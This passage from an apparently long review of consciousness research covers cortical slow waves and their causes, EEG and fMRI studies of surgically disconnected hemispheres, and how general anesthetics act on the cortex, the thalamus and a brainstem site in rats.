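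Up-states may instead end because synapses weaken with repeated use. In living cats, the electrical resistance of cortical neurons rises during an up-state. Opening potassium channels should lower the resistance, so some researchers took the rise as evidence for weakening synapses. Compte and colleagues tested this reasoning by simulating 1,024 excitatory and 256 inhibitory neurons. The potassium current ended the simulated up-states, but resistance still rose because the neurons received less input from one another as their firing declined, so the rise fits either explanation. According to *Mutual Interactions between Brain States and Alzheimer's Disease Pathology*, researchers have still not fully established why up-states end.

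Either way, the network needs strong recurrent excitation and some form of fatigue that builds up during activity and fades during silence. In another simulation, Compte and colleagues replaced the changing potassium current with a constant one. Over a range of current strengths, the network could then stay either active or silent, depending on which state it was in. This range disappeared when they weakened the excitatory connections by 20%. Without recurrent excitation, fatigue would make firing decline gradually instead of switching the network abruptly from one state to the other.

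### An illustrative model

A much simpler model shows how the strength of fatigue determines whether a network alternates or stays active. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. The activity r is 1 in an up-state and 0 in a down-state, and a is the amount of fatigue. The rules are

r = 1 if r + 0.6 − a > 0.5, and otherwise r = 0;

da/dt = (b·r − a) / 0.3.

In the inequality, r is the excitation the network already gives itself, 0.6 is a constant background drive, and 0.5 is the threshold for activity. Fatigue moves towards b, which represents the strength of the potassium currents, when the network is active and towards 0 when it is silent, with a time constant of 0.3 seconds.

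Suppose that b is 1.5. An active network stays active while 1 + 0.6 − a is greater than 0.5, so it switches off when fatigue reaches 1.1. Once it is silent, it no longer excites itself. It can restart only when 0.6 − a exceeds 0.5, so fatigue must first fall to 0.1. The durations are

up-state: 0.3 × ln[(1.5 − 0.1) / (1.5 − 1.1)] ≈ 0.38 seconds;

down-state: 0.3 × ln(1.1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.72 seconds.

The full cycle takes about 1.1 seconds, roughly the length of a slow wave.

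If neuromodulators weaken the potassium currents and b falls to 0.8, fatigue levels off at 0.8. It never reaches 1.1, so the network stays active even though its connections and background drive have not changed.

The model can also reproduce the behavior of a silent slab. If the background drive falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while b stays at 1.5, the network switches off and cannot restart on its own, because 0.4 is below the threshold even without fatigue. A brief external input then produces a single burst, as the electric pulse did in four of the silent slabs.

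Real neuromodulators do more than reduce fatigue. Acetylcholine weakens several potassium currents in cortical neurons, and noradrenaline weakens some of the same ones. When Compte and colleagues reduced only the sodium-dependent potassium current in their simulation, firing became continuous, but its average rate rose from 1 to 9 spikes per second and the neurons' resistance fell. This didn't match findings in real cats, where the average firing rate is similar in slow-wave sleep and wakefulness, and resistance is high during wakefulness. The simulation matched better when they also weakened the excitatory connections between cortical neurons, as acetylcholine does. The firing rate then rose only from 4.8 to 5.5 spikes per second as slow waves gave way to continuous activity.

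The effect of acetylcholine also depends on the condition of the tissue, and it does not make every slice resemble waking cortex. In one experiment, researchers restored to mouse slices the kind of acetylcholine stimulation that cortex receives in a living brain, and the slices produced regular up-states and down-states. A particular group of layer 5 neurons set the rhythm by firing in bursts, which they did not do in low-calcium fluid.

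### Drugs that imitate arousal

D'Andola and colleagues tested whether neuromodulators could also make a slice's response to stimulation more complex. They placed 16 electrodes over an area of visual cortex about 3 mm long and 0.9 mm wide, then stimulated layer 5 with 15 brief electric pulses, about ten seconds apart. They scored the responses much as researchers score PCI in people, but used the firing at each electrode instead of an EEG, and called the result slice PCI.

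Untreated slices had up-states of about 0.3 seconds, separated by down-states of nearly 5 seconds. A pulse triggered an up-state much like the spontaneous ones, followed by silence. When firing resumed, its timing was no longer related to the pulse. Slice PCI stopped increasing at about the time the down-state began, which suggests that the silence interrupted the chain of effects the pulse had started.

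The researchers then added noradrenaline and carbachol, a drug that activates acetylcholine receptors. The slow waves gave way to irregular fluctuations two or three times a second, with more fast activity. A pulse now set off a series of responses that could last two seconds. To check whether any increase in firing would do the same, they gave other slices kainate, which excites neurons through glutamate receptors and has little effect on potassium channels.

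| Condition | Slices of visual cortex | Firing rate, compared with untreated up-states | Average slice PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 29 | 1 | 0.103 |
| Noradrenaline and carbachol | 14 | about 1.5 times | 0.184 |
| Kainate | 15 | about 2.6 times | 0.117 |

Kainate increased firing the most, but slice PCI did not differ significantly between kainate-treated and untreated slices. More firing therefore cannot fully explain the effect of noradrenaline and carbachol. In 21 slices from prefrontal, motor and touch-related cortex, however, kainate did raise complexity, though by less than the other two drugs did. Even in visual cortex, kainate lengthened the part of the response tied to the pulse from 0.25 to 0.51 seconds. Greater excitability seems to help somewhat, though less than preventing the down-state does.

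In the slices from other areas, complexity returned to its original level after the researchers washed out the noradrenaline and carbachol, so the increase probably did not come from a gradual change in the tissue. Because the researchers gave the two drugs together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. In the waking rats that Constantinople and Bruno studied, blocking noradrenaline brought back quiet periods and blocking acetylcholine did not, but that cortex was still connected to the rest of the brain.

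The drugs worked without any new connections, so the sleep-like state of isolated cortex need not mean that its circuits are damaged. Isolation removes both the chemicals that weaken potassium currents and the incoming signals that keep neurons closer to firing. Researchers can only partly restore these conditions from outside, because drugs in a bath reach all the cells at a steady concentration, whereas a living brain varies its release of neuromodulators. The bath also cannot replace the patterned signals from the thalamus and other cortical areas. D'Andola and colleagues suggest that brain injuries that cut off ascending inputs may put otherwise intact cortex into a similar state.

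Wake-like activity in a slice is poor evidence of experience. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, carbachol also suppressed slow rhythms and made firing less synchronized in randomly connected networks of cortical neurons grown in a dish. The change from sleep-like to wake-like activity therefore does not require normal cortical anatomy.

D'Andola and colleagues say that PCI measured in slices has no relevance for consciousness, because there are no reports to calibrate it against. Human PCI also captures interactions between distant regions of the cortex, which a slice a few millimetres wide doesn't contain. A surgically disconnected human hemisphere contains such distant regions, so its activity can provide more relevant evidence about consciousness.

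## Is a surgically disconnected hemisphere conscious?

Hemispherotomy isolates a far larger piece of living human cortex than any slab or slice does. Surgeons perform it mainly on children with severe, drug-resistant epilepsy that starts in one damaged hemisphere. Afterwards the children can usually talk about what they feel and think, so the connected hemisphere clearly supports consciousness. The disconnected hemisphere stays alive in the skull, but its activity can no longer affect what the child says or does.

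### What the surgery cuts and spares

In the operation Bayne and colleagues describe, the surgeon cuts the corona radiata, the fan of fibres that joins the cortex to the structures below it. The surgeon also divides the whole corpus callosum, removes the temporal lobe, cuts the connections beneath the frontal lobe, and undercuts or removes the insula.

In another version, the surgeon starts from the midline, divides the corpus callosum, enters the fluid-filled space beneath it and cuts around the thalamus. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two boys after this operation. The cut went through the internal capsule, which carries fibres between the cortex and the thalamus, brainstem and spinal cord, but spared the long bundles that link the lobes of the same hemisphere.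 A disconnected hemisphere can therefore lose nearly all its outside connections and keep much of its internal wiring.

Split-brain surgery, or callosotomy, is much less drastic than hemispherotomy. It cuts the connections between the hemispheres but leaves each with its thalamus, sensory input and control of muscles. Experimenters can therefore test each hemisphere separately, and have found that one may be unaware of what the other perceives, although patients still experience themselves as one person. Such tests are impossible on a hemisphere disconnected by hemispherotomy.

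The two operations also affect brain activity differently. After callosotomy, fMRI signals in the two hemispheres often still rise and fall together, which suggests that shared subcortical structures help coordinate them. In the two boys, the correlation between the hemispheres' average signals was only 0.09 and 0.03. The median was 0.50 in one boy's control group and 0.75 in the other's.

### The proposal of an island of awareness

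One reason to think a disconnected hemisphere might be an island of awareness is that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness. People remain conscious after surgeons remove a whole hemisphere. The Wada test, in which doctors briefly anesthetize one hemisphere to find out which side controls speech, also provides evidence. If either hemisphere can support experience without the other, cutting the links between them need not end experience in either.

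The single hemisphere in these cases still has its thalamus and brainstem, so this argument shows only that a hemisphere can be conscious without the other hemisphere, not that it can be conscious without subcortical input.

Unlike a brain organoid, a disconnected hemisphere developed in a body that was in contact with the world. If experience requires past contact with the world but not continuing contact, consciousness is more plausible in the hemisphere than in the organoid. This argument is weaker for the youngest patients, some of whom have the operation in their first year of life.

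In 2020 there was little evidence about activity in disconnected hemispheres. Bayne and colleagues cited recordings made during surgery, in which disconnected cortex near the diseased tissue had less electrical power than before but stronger local connectivity. The patients were under general anesthesia, so the recordings could not show how the cortex would behave once they woke. Bayne and colleagues also cited an fMRI study of a child whose disconnected left hemisphere seemed to respond during a task, which nobody had explained. The experiments on isolated slabs of animal cortex suggested a sleep-like state. Bayne and colleagues therefore left open whether a disconnected hemisphere has activity as complex as the other hemisphere's or falls permanently into something like deep sleep.

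The answer also matters for the patients. If the hemisphere were conscious, its experiences might belong to a second subject whose interests differed from those of the person who can speak. Or one person might have two streams of experience but be able to report only one. Theodor Rüber, a researcher at University Hospital Bonn who studies these patients, told Scientific American (*Can a severed brain remain conscious?*) that he had always imagined any such experience as something like dreaming.

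### EEG recordings from ten awake children

Colombo and colleagues studied what disconnected cortex does while the patient is awake. They selected ten children from the records of an epilepsy surgery centre in Milan who had had a waking EEG in the year before surgery and another at least six months after it. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them, and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side in the other three, leaving the frontal lobe connected.

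The children were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording. Six had brain damage from a lack of blood or oxygen around birth, and four had malformed cortex. The second recording took place 7 to 35 months after surgery. The children lay on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. A neurologist removed every stretch with epileptic discharges, which left 4 to 13 minutes of background activity per recording.

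Each EEG used 19 scalp electrodes. The researchers measured the voltage between neighbouring electrodes on the same side of the head, which helped separate the two hemispheres' signals. They calculated slow-wave power (the strength of activity between 0.5 and 2 Hz) and the spectral exponent, which becomes more negative as power shifts from fast to slow activity.

An 11-year-old girl who had had a stroke around birth developed slow waves of more than 50 microvolts over her disconnected left hemisphere after surgery, although she was awake. The same change occurred throughout the group.

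| Measure | Disconnected cortex after surgery | Matching area of the opposite hemisphere after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-wave power | Higher than before in all 10 children | Higher in 9, but the average change was not statistically significant |
| Spectral exponent | More negative than before in all 10 children | More negative in 5, with no significant average change |
| Exponent compared with healthy children | Between sleep stages N2 and N3 | Closest to wakefulness |

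The comparison used EEGs from 44 healthy children aged 2 to 16, recorded before and during a daytime nap. All of them had reached N3, the deepest of the three stages of non-REM sleep. Before surgery, the diseased cortex of the ten patients had exponents between those of wakefulness and N1, the lightest stage. After surgery, nine of the ten values were below the range of the waking children, and the tenth was lower than all but one of theirs. All ten patients had lower values than healthy children of similar ages had in either wakefulness or N1.

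However, the disconnected cortex was not in ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were larger than those typical of waking children but smaller than those of N2 and N3 sleep, and each wave lasted longer. Sleep spindles were absent, as in rats without a thalamus. Anil Seth, who took part in the study, told Scientific American that the state should not really be called sleep, because normal sleep is a carefully coordinated process. The disconnected hemisphere has lost one of the main structures that coordinate sleep.

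Colombo and colleagues trace the unusual shape of the waves to the same loss. The thalamus normally helps distant parts of the cortex enter up-states together. Without it, slow waves may start in many places at slightly different times, and their sum at the scalp would be lower and more drawn out. The loss of excitation from other cortex may also contribute. The size of the isolated tissue is unlikely to be the main reason, because even an isolated cat gyrus produced slow waves at nearly the normal rate.

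### What the opposite hemisphere reveals about the cause

The surgery disconnected the hemispheres from each other, but it disconnected only one from the thalamus and brainstem. The other hemisphere kept a spectral exponent typical of wakefulness, which suggests that losing the connections between hemispheres is not enough to produce prominent slow waves. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the loss of subcortical input was the main cause of the slowing, and they note that EEG studies after split-brain surgery support this.

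The comparison is strong because both hemispheres belong to the same child, share a blood supply and were recorded at the same time, so drugs, drowsiness or boredom would have affected both.

The comparison with the opposite hemisphere is imperfect. Slow-wave power also rose in nine of the ten opposite hemispheres, and ten children are too few to rule out a small effect of losing the corpus callosum. The opposite hemisphere was also healthier, so it may have coped better with that loss. In the three children with a posterior disconnection, the isolated lobes were also cut off from the frontal lobe on their own side, which did not happen in the opposite hemisphere, but these children's results resembled those of the other seven.

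The comparison also cannot show which subcortical input matters most. Constantinople and Bruno's experiments on waking rats suggest that neuromodulators are the more important loss, but no one has done an equivalent experiment in people.

The children could be followed for longer than the animals in the experiments, and their disconnected cortex still had a sleep-like EEG up to three years after surgery. Some cats, by contrast, regained a waking EEG about a month after a midbrain cut. This difference supports the view that the cats' recovery depended on the subcortical structures still attached to their cortex.

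### Brain networks in the disconnected hemisphere

Before the EEG study, Blauwblomme and colleagues had scanned their two patients with fMRI, without sedation, about three years after surgery. Blood flow in the disconnected hemisphere was about 37% of the control average in one boy and 76% in the other, but its regions still formed recognisable networks, including the default-mode network and those for vision, hearing and movement.

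Some of this apparent organisation could have come from blood vessels. In one boy, the disconnected cortex seemed linked to the cerebellum, which should have been impossible after the surgery. The link disappeared when the researchers subtracted the signal from a large vein that drains both hemispheres. The networks within the hemisphere remained after the same correction, so this vein's signal cannot fully explain them.

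Blauwblomme and colleagues also tried to estimate the hemisphere's level of consciousness. They trained a computer program on fMRI scans of 26 minimally conscious and 19 vegetative patients, then gave it the older boy's scans. It put the probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group at 0.96 for his connected hemisphere and 0.65 for the disconnected one. Blauwblomme's group describes the disconnected hemisphere as closer to the vegetative patients, whereas Colombo and colleagues read the same result as matching the minimally conscious state.

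Neither reading is strong evidence. The program had only two categories, both for adults with severe brain damage, so it labelled even the connected hemisphere of a boy who attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages "minimally conscious". The scores suggest that the two hemispheres differed, but they do not show how aware the disconnected one was.

*Intrinsic Resting-State Functional Connectivity in the Isolated and Connected Hemisphere After Hemispherotomy* (Bauer, Markett and colleagues, 2021), a study from Bonn, examined 28 patients, nine of whom had enough intact tissue in the disconnected hemisphere to analyse. Networks in that hemisphere were still present but less distinct than in healthy people, with weaker correlations between regions in the same network and stronger correlations between regions in different networks.

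A 2024 preprint from the same group, *Intact functional brain networks in the isolated hemisphere of people after hemispherotomy*, again found all seven of the large networks that researchers usually distinguish, and raised the possibility of islands of awareness. The networks were less distinct than normal in both the isolated and the connected hemispheres. Since the patients are plainly conscious through their connected hemispheres, less distinct networks cannot by themselves be a sign of unconsciousness.

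In the newest study, Bauer and colleagues focused on the default-mode network. They included 26 patients and 24 healthy controls, but could use the disconnected hemisphere of only eight patients because the damage in the rest overlapped too much with the network's regions. The group had been scanned between 2011 and 2015, and the similar patient numbers suggest that the three Bonn analyses draw on largely the same people, so they are better treated as one body of evidence than as three replications.

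In the eight disconnected hemispheres, activity in the precuneus still rose and fell with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the network. These correlations did not differ significantly in strength from those in the controls. Activity in each hemisphere's network was not significantly correlated with activity in the other hemisphere. Two patients also had scans before surgery, when the network spanned both hemispheres. After surgery, each hemisphere had a separate half of the network, although in one patient the disconnected half had no link to the medial prefrontal cortex at five months.

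In a healthy brain, activity in some regions outside the default-mode network tends to fall when activity in the network rises. This negative correlation was significantly weaker in the disconnected hemispheres, particularly in temporal and upper frontal areas. Bauer and colleagues suggest that if these hemispheres are conscious at all, their level of consciousness may be lower than in normal wakefulness.

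Eight hemispheres are too few to show that the positive correlations were normal, because a moderate weakening could easily have been missed. Two of the network's regions, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex, also lie next to the midline, where smoothing the images can mix signals from the two hemispheres. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully exclude such mixing, so some of the activity that seemed to come from the disconnected hemisphere may have come from the conscious one.

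The negative correlations are also hard to interpret because the analysis subtracted the average signal of the whole brain, a common step that can create or strengthen negative correlations. After hemispherotomy, that average combines two hemispheres whose activity is no longer coordinated, so subtracting it may have a different effect than in a healthy brain.

### How slow waves and preserved networks can coexist

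The EEG and fMRI results seem to conflict only if preserved networks imply wakefulness. The two methods measure different things on different timescales. A slow wave in the EEG lasts about a second, but Bauer and colleagues filtered their fMRI scans to keep changes that take roughly 12 to 110 seconds. Neurons could alternate between firing and silence every second or two while overall activity in connected regions rose and fell together over half a minute.

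The surgery makes this likely, because the midline version leaves the long fibre bundles within the hemisphere intact. Regions joined by these fibres can still influence one another even if the whole hemisphere is in a sleep-like state. Blauwblomme and colleagues also suspected that the surviving anatomy was shaping the activity they saw. Slow waves and strong fMRI correlations may even be linked. Colombo and colleagues cite rodent research associating slow waves with unusually high connectivity in the default-mode network.

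Bauer and colleagues write that the network breaks down under propofol and ketamine and in disorders of consciousness, unlike the preserved pattern in the disconnected hemisphere. But Colombo and colleagues cite research in which it persisted in such states. Both can be true, because correlations can weaken considerably and still form a recognisable network. The ketamine finding is also weak evidence about unconsciousness, because people can be conscious under the drug.

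The EEG evidence should therefore count for more. A preserved default-mode network is compatible with the hemisphere being conscious or unconscious, whereas a sleep-like spectral exponent is much more common in unconscious people than in conscious ones. Comparing EEG and fMRI recordings from the same disconnected hemispheres would still be useful, but no one has published such recordings. If the same hemisphere had both slow waves and a normal default-mode network, there would be no reason to think that the Milan and Bonn patients differed in an important way.

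### Limits of the EEG evidence

The disconnected cortex in the Milan study was diseased before surgery. Its spectral exponent was already lower than that of the opposite hemisphere, perhaps because of malformed tissue, scarring or local slow waves that help to suppress seizures. Disease alone cannot explain the results, because the exponent fell further in every child after surgery. But healthy cortex might react differently to isolation, and surgeons don't disconnect healthy hemispheres, so this surgery can't show whether it does. Damage from the operation may also have added to the effect, since EEGs commonly contain slow waves near strokes and other injuries.

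The EEG used only 19 electrodes, so it measured the combined activity of large areas and could have missed a small region with a waking pattern. In some sleep disorders, people move or act while still in non-REM sleep, and electrodes inside the brain have recorded waking activity in parts of their cortex while the scalp EEG continued to look like sleep.

The researchers were limited to existing clinical recordings. They included only children with a good surgical outcome and enough clean EEG, and each child contributed one recording after surgery. Those few minutes cannot show whether the disconnected hemisphere stays in one state or has its own cycle. The study also had no sleep recordings, which might have shown whether the hemisphere changes when the rest of the brain falls asleep. The claim that slow waves persist for years comes from different children recorded at different times after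 surgery, because no child was recorded repeatedly.

Even a perfect measurement of slow waves would not show whether the disconnected hemisphere has experiences. In a large survey of people woken from N3 sleep, about 70% of awakenings produced no report of any experience, but the rest did. If the hemisphere were like a brain in N3, it could quite possibly dream occasionally.

The details of a disconnected hemisphere's slow waves make dreams less likely than this figure suggests. Sleep produces two types of slow wave. Large, steep waves that spread across the cortex probably result from bursts of arousing input from the brainstem and thalamus. Fast activity follows them, and people woken when they are common tend to report dreams. Small, shallow waves arise locally within the cortex with no fast activity after them, and people woken when these are common tend to report no experience. The waves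 in disconnected hemispheres resemble the small, shallow type, and these hemispheres have lost the inputs that seem to produce the large, steep type. Confirming the match would require a denser set of electrodes, because the distinction depends partly on where the waves begin and how they spread.

A more direct objection to treating slow waves as evidence of unconsciousness is that conscious people with Angelman syndrome have them. Slow waves can also accompany experience under 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic drug. Slow waves on the scalp are therefore compatible with experience, at least in a brain that still has its thalamus and arousal system. These cases prevent a firm conclusion about the disconnected hemisphere, but they give no positive reason to think that it is conscious, as behaviour does in Angelman syndrome.

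Colombo and colleagues tentatively conclude that awareness in the disconnected hemisphere is absent or reduced. Reduced awareness could range from brief fragments of a dream to a dim but continuous stream of experience, and the recordings cannot distinguish these from no experience at all.

### Tests that could narrow the question

PCI could help because it has detected consciousness in some brain-injured patients whose EEGs contained strong slow waves. If a pulse to the disconnected hemisphere set off a varied response across several lobes, and the score fell in the range seen in waking or dreaming people, the case for an island of awareness would be much stronger. A brief, local response would fit the sleep-like EEG.

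A low score would be less informative than a high one because of the calibration problem. Measuring the complexity of the ordinary EEG would avoid the risk of provoking a seizure, but it would not directly test how one region affects another.

Electrodes inside the hemisphere could reveal waking activity that scalp recordings miss. In one recent case, doctors recorded from part of a frontal lobe after surgeons had isolated it. Slow waves dominated the EEG, and the internal electrodes picked up local burst suppression, in which short bursts of activity interrupt near-silence. Burst suppression is typical of very deep anesthesia and profound coma, so it is evidence against awareness in that piece of cortex. However, the piece was much smaller than a hemisphere. Doctors implant such electrodes only for medical reasons, often because seizures have continued, so the patients available for study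 may not be typical.

Smells can still reach a disconnected hemisphere if its olfactory bulb is attached, so researchers could present familiar and unfamiliar odours and look for different responses in the disconnected cortex. The hemisphere cannot control sniffing, so the evidence would have to come from brain recordings. Researchers could also check whether a smell briefly replaces the slow waves with faster activity, as it did in kittens with an isolated forebrain, although the kittens' hypothalamus and basal forebrain may have caused that change.

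If the disconnected hemisphere responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells, that would show that it retains and uses information, but brains can do this without awareness. The hemisphere would also not be a true island, because sensory input would still shape its activity.

Bayne and colleagues suggest testing animals after a similar operation, with and without preserved visual input to the disconnected hemisphere. Experimenters could study healthy cortex and record from it repeatedly, which would remove two of the main weaknesses of the human studies. The animal could not report through the disconnected side either, so these experiments would show more clearly what isolated cortex can do but would not prove whether it has experiences.

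## What does general anesthesia reveal about cortex and its inputs?

General anesthesia makes a person unresponsive without cutting any of the brain's connections. Unlike a disconnected hemisphere, an anesthetized person recovers and can describe any experiences they remember. But the drug reaches the cortex, thalamus and brainstem together, and researchers still disagree about where it must act to abolish consciousness.

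### Responsiveness, connection and experience

An anesthetic can take away the ability to respond, awareness of the surroundings, or experience of any kind. Anesthesiologists call awareness of the surroundings connected consciousness. Dreaming is an example of disconnected consciousness, because the dreamer has experiences but does not perceive the surroundings.

| Condition | Responds to commands | Aware of surroundings | Has experiences |
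|---|---|---|---|
| Awake but completely paralysed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Squeezing a hand on command during anesthesia | Yes | Yes, at least briefly | Very probably |
| Ketamine dream | No | No | Yes |
| Anesthesia with nothing to report afterwards | No | Probably not | Uncertain |

Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so they could not move even if they were awake. The review *General Anesthesia* describes the isolated forearm technique, which leaves one hand able to move. Before giving the drug, the anesthesiologist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm to keep the drug out of the forearm. A patient who hears and understands a command can then squeeze the anesthesiologist's hand.

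*Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) used this technique on 338 patients aged 18 to 40, shortly after doctors had inserted a breathing tube. Thirty-seven (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. The odds of a response were less than half as high in patients who had received anesthetic continuously until the doctors began inserting the tube. A single dose can start to wear off by then, so the 11% figure does not apply to an entire operation.

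The researchers also spoke nonsense to the patients to check whether any voice would make them move. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four responded to the nonsense but not to the command. Some of the movements were therefore probably not answers, but reflexes alone would not easily explain why patients responded to commands more often. The estimated rate also depends on what is happening to the patient. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) cites earlier evidence that it may approach 37% after a painful stimulus.

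According to the University of Sydney (2022), none of the patients remembered the commands, although one recalled the surgery. This supports the concern that people in PCI's benchmark who reported no experience may have had one and forgotten it.

People given ketamine can be unresponsive yet later remember vivid experiences. In 2015, Sarasso and colleagues measured PCI in 18 healthy volunteers made unresponsive with propofol, xenon or ketamine. The volunteers given propofol or xenon reported no experiences on waking, while those given ketamine described long, vivid dreams. A magnetic pulse to the cortex produced a weak local response under propofol and a large wave that was much the same everywhere under xenon. PCI fell under both drugs. Under ketamine, the response was as varied as in wakefulness and PCI stayed high.

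Xenon and ketamine both block NMDA receptors, one of the main kinds of glutamate receptor, but they had opposite effects on PCI and on what people later reported. Both drugs also act on other molecules, which may explain the difference. We therefore can't predict whether a person will have experiences under a drug from its best-known molecular target alone.

People can have experiences under other anesthetics too. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, gave volunteers propofol or dexmedetomidine, a sedative that reduces the release of noradrenaline, until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them immediately. Most had been having experiences generated by their own brains, as in a dream. Valli, Radek and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye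 movement sleep*, compared such reports with those of sleepers. Smaller doses and quicker interviews may explain why these volunteers reported more than Sarasso's propofol group.

### A brainstem site that can induce anesthesia

Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, contrast two explanations of how anesthetics work. In the traditional one, which they call the "wet-blanket" hypothesis, the drug spreads through the brain and directly suppresses the cortex until it can no longer sustain experience. In the alternative, the drug acts on a few cells that control arousal, and their axons carry the effect to the cortex and spinal cord.

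Devor's group looked for such cells by injecting pentobarbital, a barbiturate that mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA, at points throughout the rat brain. It caused anesthesia at only one small site, where the pons meets the midbrain, which the group named the mesopontine tegmental anesthesia area (MPTA). Rats injected there went limp, stopped reacting to pain and developed a sleep-like EEG.

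An injection of 10 nanolitres on one side was enough to cause anesthesia within a minute or two. The researchers calculated that this volume reached no more than about 1,900 neurons. The same dose had no effect when injected into the bloodstream or less than a millimetre off target, so the drug could not have worked by spreading to the cortex.

Lidocaine and tetrodotoxin, which stop neurons from firing, did not cause anesthesia when the researchers injected them into the area. Destroying its cells with ibotenic acid did not cause coma either. If pentobarbital worked by silencing cells that keep the animal awake, silencing them in another way should also have caused anesthesia.

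Baron and Devor explain this with two groups of cells in the MPTA. During wakefulness, inhibitory cells restrain a set of "effector" neurons. Pentobarbital quiets the inhibitory cells, so the effector neurons begin to fire and suppress activity in the cortex. Lidocaine silences both groups, so the effector neurons don't suppress the cortex. When the researchers excited the effector neurons directly with a genetic technique, the animals became anesthetized, which supports the explanation. A year earlier, Grady and colleagues thought pentobarbital probably silenced neurons needed for wakefulness, but they acknowledged that the lidocaine and lesion results did not fit this explanation.

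The lesions made the rats much less sensitive to pentobarbital and propofol. Researchers had to raise the dose almost to a lethal level before the animals lost the righting reflex, which makes an animal roll over when someone puts it on its back. At ordinary doses, the drugs would still have reached the cortex, yet the rats remained responsive. This suggests that the direct effect of an ordinary dose on the cortex is not enough to cause anesthesia.

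The lesioned rats also slept less than normal rats, so they might have resisted the drugs because they were more aroused. However, a general increase in arousal would probably have weakened ketamine and the sedative medetomidine too, and both were as potent in the lesioned rats as in other rats.

Baron and Devor conclude that the wet-blanket hypothesis can be ruled out. This conclusion is stronger than their results support. Very high doses still anesthetized the lesioned rats, so the drugs can also act outside the lesioned area.

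Two other laboratories reproduced the effect with barbiturates, but in one of them, injecting propofol reduced responses to pain without causing unconsciousness. *Regional knockdown of NDUFS4 implicates a thalamocortical circuit mediating anesthetic sensitivity* tested the area in mice by disabling a gene that mitochondria need to produce energy normally. Mice that lack this gene throughout the body are unusually sensitive to inhaled anesthetics. Disabling it only in the MPTA lowered the concentration of isoflurane needed to abolish the righting reflex, but not the concentration of halothane. It did not change the mice's response to a tail clamp under either drug. The area may therefore matter more for some anesthetics, and for some of their effects, than for others.

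In *Loss-of-consciousness*, Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues (2025), from Devor's group, looked for natural signals that anesthetics might imitate in this area. They traced its incoming fibres and found many neurons that release GABA. These neurons could act on the area during sleep or fainting, although anatomical tracing does not show when they are active.

It is less certain that the injected rats had no experiences. When pentobarbital reaches the whole brain, the EEG shows continuous slow waves. After an injection into the MPTA, it alternated between slow waves and a pattern like that of REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid. The rats may therefore have been dreaming some of the time while unresponsive, and their limpness and EEG cannot rule this out.

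### Deep structures in the return of consciousness

Recovery from anesthesia also provides evidence about the role of deep structures. In 2012, Långsjö and colleagues used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure brain blood flow in volunteers as they regained the ability to follow a spoken command. Some had received dexmedetomidine. A voice can briefly rouse someone under this drug while the amount in the body stays the same, so differences between a person's scans reflect the change in their state more than a change in dose.

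Responses returned as the brainstem, thalamus, hypothalamus and anterior cingulate cortex became active, while much of the neocortex had not yet recovered. Parts of the frontal and parietal cortex also became functionally connected with these regions. This suggests that a person can respond before activity has returned to normal across the cortex.

The anterior cingulate is itself cortex, and the connected frontal and parietal areas were active too, so the result does not suggest that the cortex was unnecessary. Each PET scan also combines about a minute of activity, so it cannot show which region became active a few seconds before another. The volunteers had to follow a command, so the scans captured the return of connected consciousness, and some volunteers might already have been dreaming before they responded.

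In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023) found that thalamic activity fell when people lost contact with their surroundings under propofol, dexmedetomidine or sevoflurane. It did not fall under S-ketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms. A person can therefore lose contact with the world without a general drop in thalamic activity. The finding also leaves open the possibility that an active thalamus helps sustain ketamine dreams.

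### Cortical and deep recordings as consciousness fades

Velly, Rey and colleagues (2007), in *Differential dynamic of action on cortical and subcortical structures of anesthetic agents*, recorded brain activity as patients lost consciousness and reached the opposite conclusion. The 25 patients had Parkinson's disease and already had electrodes deep in the brain as part of their treatment. Thirteen received propofol and 12 received sevoflurane, an inhaled anesthetic. The researchers recorded from the deep electrode and from two scalp electrodes over the frontal cortex.

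The cortical EEG slowed sharply when the patients lost consciousness, while the signal from the deep electrode changed little. Only the cortical measures could distinguish conscious from unconscious patients. The deep signal was better at predicting whether a patient would move when doctors put an instrument into the throat. Velly and colleagues concluded that anesthetics cause unconsciousness mainly by acting on the cortex and prevent movement by acting on deeper structures.

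An editorial in the same issue, *The Search for Structures and Mechanisms*, pointed out several limits. A single frontal recording may not represent the whole cortex. The deep signal contained fast spindles, which are signs of inhibition but can make a spectrum look more active. The cortex may have slowed because arousal signals from below had weakened, rather than because the drug acted on cortical cells.

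The position of the deep electrodes is another weakness. Surgeons treating Parkinson's disease usually place them in structures that help control movement, so an unchanged signal there reveals little about the arousal cells of the brainstem. The study shows that the cortical EEG changes when consciousness is lost, but not where the change begins.

### Sounds that reach an anesthetized cortex

Recording brain activity while sounds play can show whether anesthesia stops signals before or after they reach the cortex. Krom, Marmelshtein and colleagues (2020), in *Anesthesia-induced loss of consciousness disrupts auditory responses beyond primary cortex*, studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients responded to a particular sound while the researchers gradually increased the dose of propofol until the responses stopped.

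While the patients were awake, sounds activated many association areas, which combine information from different senses and from memory. After they became unresponsive, the activity was weaker and confined to auditory regions. Neurons in the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive sound signals, still fired in response to sounds, but most responses in higher auditory areas were much weaker. The thalamus was therefore still passing on signals, and a response in primary auditory cortex was not enough to keep the patients responding to sounds.

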